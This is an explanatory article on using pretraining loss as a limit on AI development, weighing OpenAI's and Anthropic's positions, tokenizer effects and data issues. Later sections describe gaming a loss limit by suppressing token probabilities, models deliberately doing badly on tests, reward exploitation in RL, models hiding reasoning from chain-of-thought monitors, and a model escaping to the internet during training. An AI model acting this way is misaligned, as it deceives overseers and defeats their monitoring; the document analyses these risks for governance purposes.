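| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the right token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
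|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later, unnamed model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 50% | Further transformative abilities, not yet known |

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) describes the data behind these figures as drawn from OpenAI's internal codebase. So as models got better at predicting one company's code, they also got better at conversation, mathematics and cybersecurity. This is some evidence of a broad underlying ability, but it would be much stronger if someone had forecast the pattern. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at these values. In a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky,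 a longtime writer on AI risk, said that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which values.

Loss has fallen over the years, so any ability that appeared during those years had to appear at some level of loss. A better test would be to forecast that a particular ability will appear at a particular loss. Pachocki expects new abilities in the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but his forecast is too vague for this test because he doesn't say what they will be. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he adds that OpenAI may not be testing for them today.

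This uncertainty is part of Pachocki's argument for limits. He has seen answers to long-standing mathematical questions arrive one after another, and he thinks AI research could change just as suddenly. Simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and AI could start finding many of them as soon as 2027. Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI's loss already fell much faster in 2026, which the company attributes mainly to long-term investment in research and computing and only partly to automation.

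Pachocki expects methods for checking models' behaviour to get worse at the same time, so he wants common limits, based on perplexity "and other measurements". Each limit would hold until developers reached a safety milestone, and they could then move on to the next. One milestone could be a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning.

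He also lists four weaknesses of the measure, which Mint reproduces:

- Developers use different test data and different mixtures of training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It leaves out advances after pretraining, most notably step-by-step reasoning.
- Nobody knows the lowest possible loss, and near that floor small gains will go with larger leaps in intelligence.

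### Three years in which the loss hardly moved

Pretraining loss leaves out later training, and this greatly changes the history of progress it shows. Mowshowitz points out that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models barely changed between GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Meanwhile, the ECI rose from 122 to 152. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and then dropped steeply.

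The ECI therefore shows progress speeding up in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while OpenAI's loss curve shows it speeding up in 2026. Both can be right, because the ECI measures what finished models can do and loss measures only one stage of building them. Someone who followed only loss would have missed nearly all the progress of 2024 and 2025.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) makes the same objection with figures for individual models. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in return for OpenAI's and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later. The table gives Kaplan's figures as reported in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). The scores are on Anthropic's internal version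 of the ECI.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points while loss fell by 0.002. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models took about a year and a half to gain that much. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower on the index. If developers had agreed in 2024 not to build models with a loss below 0.89, the agreement would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

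Kaplan concludes that loss tends to give a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one. A developer with a very good pretrained model can expect the finished model to be at least fairly capable. But a limit is supposed to guarantee a maximum level of capability, and loss can't do that.

The same figures also provide some evidence for Pachocki's view. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long stage of reasoning, so comparing them comes closer to isolating the effect of pretraining. GPT-4.5 had the lower loss and scored 10 points higher. This is what we would expect if loss predicts ability among models with similar later training, though one pair of models can't establish that, and the two also differed in other ways.

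Pachocki would also describe o3 differently, because in his account pretraining creates abilities that are hidden at first and RL then brings them out. GPT-4 could already make some use of step-by-step reasoning, and OpenAI developed that into the reasoning models. Kaplan's figures can't show whether RL created o3's abilities or only brought them out. The distinction hardly matters for a limit on development, because people will use or misuse the finished model either way.

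### How far can models improve at the same loss?

If RL soon ran out of hidden abilities to bring out, a limit on loss would still stop progress after a delay. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), looked for evidence among open-weight reasoning models. Ivanov estimated that the ECI rose 52% as fast among models whose base models had the same perplexity as it did among the best open models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture of other pretraining data.

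If leading models were gaining 16 ECI points a year, on this estimate they would still gain about 8 a year under a strict limit on loss. The real reduction would probably be smaller, since developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money and staff into everything else. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed frontier models. Open developers can also train their models on the outputs of stronger closed models, which may raise their scores without improving their base models. A limit on the whole industry would make this less useful.

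RL may also be a slow substitute for pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets feedback on every token, while in RL it may write thousands of tokens and then learn only whether its final answer was right. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that a model gets between a thousand and a million times less information from an hour of RL than from an hour of pretraining. But a small amount of relevant information can still improve a model a lot, as the rise from GPT-4o to o3 shows.

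In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. That AI could then build still more capable systems under the same limit on loss. Nobody has shown this, but anyone who relies on a loss limit to prevent runaway progress has to assume it is false.

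### Why two developers' figures don't match

Loss is an average per token, and developers split text into tokens in different ways, so two equally good models can have different losses. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte file equally well, each with a total loss of 240. If one model splits the file into 300 tokens, its average loss is 0.80. If the other splits it into 240 longer tokens, its average is 1.00. For this reason, Lambert warns in *Perplexity of a probability distribution* that changing the vocabulary is enough to reduce perplexity, a measure calculated from the loss.

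Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, which divides the total loss by the length of the file. Both models in the example then get 0.35. MAI-2 Base shares OpenAI's tokenizer, so its log-perplexity of 0.819 on OpenAI's test data needed no conversion. Suleyman says this is in the same range as the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Changing tokenizers could also distort a single company's loss curve. OpenAI switched tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's curve may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens on OpenAI's code, a model with a loss of 0.86 under the old tokenizer would have a loss of 0.905 under the new one and look no better than GPT-4. The switch could therefore explain part of the flat stretch after GPT-4. The comparison between GPT-4o, o1 and o3 is safer because all three came after the switch.

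Loss in bits per byte still depends on the test data. Code contains many predictable brackets and repeated names, so models usually have a lower loss on it than on a novel. A model trained mostly on code will also do better on a test of code, even if it is no better at anything else. Faisal reports that Anthropic measures loss on its own data and in its own units. Kaplan therefore compares the shapes of the two companies' curves but not their heights.

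According to Mowshowitz, Ord worries that even the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Newer models could therefore have gained an advantage from training on code that happened to resemble that data. Microsoft's result is modest evidence against this explanation, since a separately trained model also got a value far below GPT-4's. Kaplan's curve for Anthropic also falls over time.

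Testing all frontier developers' models on the same dataset could remove much of the uncertainty. Larsen and colleagues think a reasonable third party could put together such a dataset fairly easily. It would have to stay secret, because a developer that trained on it would get a meaninglessly low loss.

### How a developer could get around a limit

Competition over benchmarks gives developers a reason to make their models look better than they are, whereas a limit on capability gives developers close to the threshold a reason to make them look worse. The usual safeguards against benchmark chasing, such as new questions, don't help with this.

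Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example. A very capable model could surely work without the letter Z, but if it gave every token containing a Z a probability of zero, its loss would be infinite, since −ln 0 is infinite. It would then satisfy any rule that sets a minimum loss. An auditor would notice this at once, but a subtler version could be enough. Suppose a developer makes its model assign one thousandth of the proper probability to a kind of token that makes up 1% of the text. This raises the average loss by about 0.07 (ln 1,000 divided by 100), so a model with a true loss of 0.70 would have a measured loss of 0.77.

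Auditors could read the training code and data, or retrain the model briefly to recover the hidden ability. But it may be unclear what counts as cheating. Developers have legitimate reasons to change the tokenizer, or to train a model to predict several tokens at once instead of only the next one. Either change could raise the official loss without making the finished model weaker.

Customers provide some protection against inflated benchmark scores because they notice when a model disappoints them, but they have no reason to complain about a model that is better than its official figure. A company also has much more money at stake when a number decides whether it may train its next model than when the number only decides its ranking. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days in September 2026 after one of them reached the internet during training. Infobae's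 *Otra vez la burra al trigo* (2026) reports that the company says even this short pause made it less competitive.

Researchers would also keep discovering better pretraining methods while a limit on loss prevented their companies from using them at full scale. If the limit were then raised, or one company broke it, progress could catch up quickly. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods as well. They still favour the proposal as it stands, because delay gives people more time to work on safety, and some limits might last or loosen only gradually.

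### Would more RL be more dangerous?

Kaplan's main safety objection is that a limit on loss would push developers towards smaller pretrained models with more RL. In RL, a developer writes tasks and a scoring rule. If the rule has flaws, the model may learn to exploit them, and it may carry this habit into real work.

As evidence, Kaplan points to Anthropic's automated tests of misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists scores of 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. The scores fall as the pretrained models get larger. But these are only four models from one company, which also ran the tests, and they may differ in more than size. Kaplan also warns that more capable models are more aware of being tested, so some of the improvement may appear only during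 tests.

Kaplan also concedes a point in favour of a limit on loss. A stronger pretrained model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. Both make it harder to supervise a model by reading its reasoning, the problem Pachocki wants to solve before pretraining goes further. Kaplan would also make the separate models that monitor others more capable, so that they can catch particular kinds of misconduct, such as escaping from a closed test environment.

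Much of the disagreement about limits is about whether silent reasoning in larger models is a greater danger than bad habits learned in RL. Four test scores aren't enough to answer that question. Researchers could train two models to the same overall capability, one with more pretraining and the other with more RL, and compare how often each misbehaves and how often monitors detect it.

### What each side would measure

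Laws already use a cruder number than loss, the amount of computation used in training. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and that Anthropic now recommends a threshold of 10²⁵. Anthropic had called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it supported California's SB 53. A loss limit would at least account for better pretraining methods, which let developers build an equally good model with less computation.

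Kaplan's examples refute a limit on loss alone more clearly than they refute Pachocki's full proposal, which includes unspecified "other measurements". Kaplan would share loss data but base the limits on other measures. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants a capability score, such as the ECI, taken after all training, along with direct tests of whether models can evade monitors and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. Kaplan also supports a delay before a company uses a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

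Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) summarises related figures that Anthropic published in September. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work and took some part in more than 90%. Monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions by AI agents. In one week of July, 6% of the computation for AI research and development went to safety work.

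These figures relate more directly than any test score to the feared outcome, in which AI improves itself without human control. They are also harder to interpret. A low rate of blocked decisions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. The 26% depends on how Anthropic divides research into pieces and decides who led each one.

Outside observers mostly welcomed the publication of loss figures but did not treat loss as a sufficient measure. In comments quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. Lorica (2026) argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that the share of development work done by AI and the quality of monitoring deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures.

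If Kaplan's preferred capability score became a limit, companies would have the same incentive to manipulate it as they would with loss. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one setup and 99.9% with another, and a company close to a limit would have good reason to report the lower score. A model that recognises a test could also do badly on purpose. Loss may be harder for the model itself to manipulate, because developers can measure it before they train the model to pursue goals.

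Using both numbers would close some of the gaps. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, and an index limit of 145 would have stopped o3. But rival companies would have to agree on two thresholds, and they haven't yet agreed on one. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders called for limits on how far AI may surpass people. They suggested a possible yardstick but, as Infobae points out, named no value, deadline or referee.
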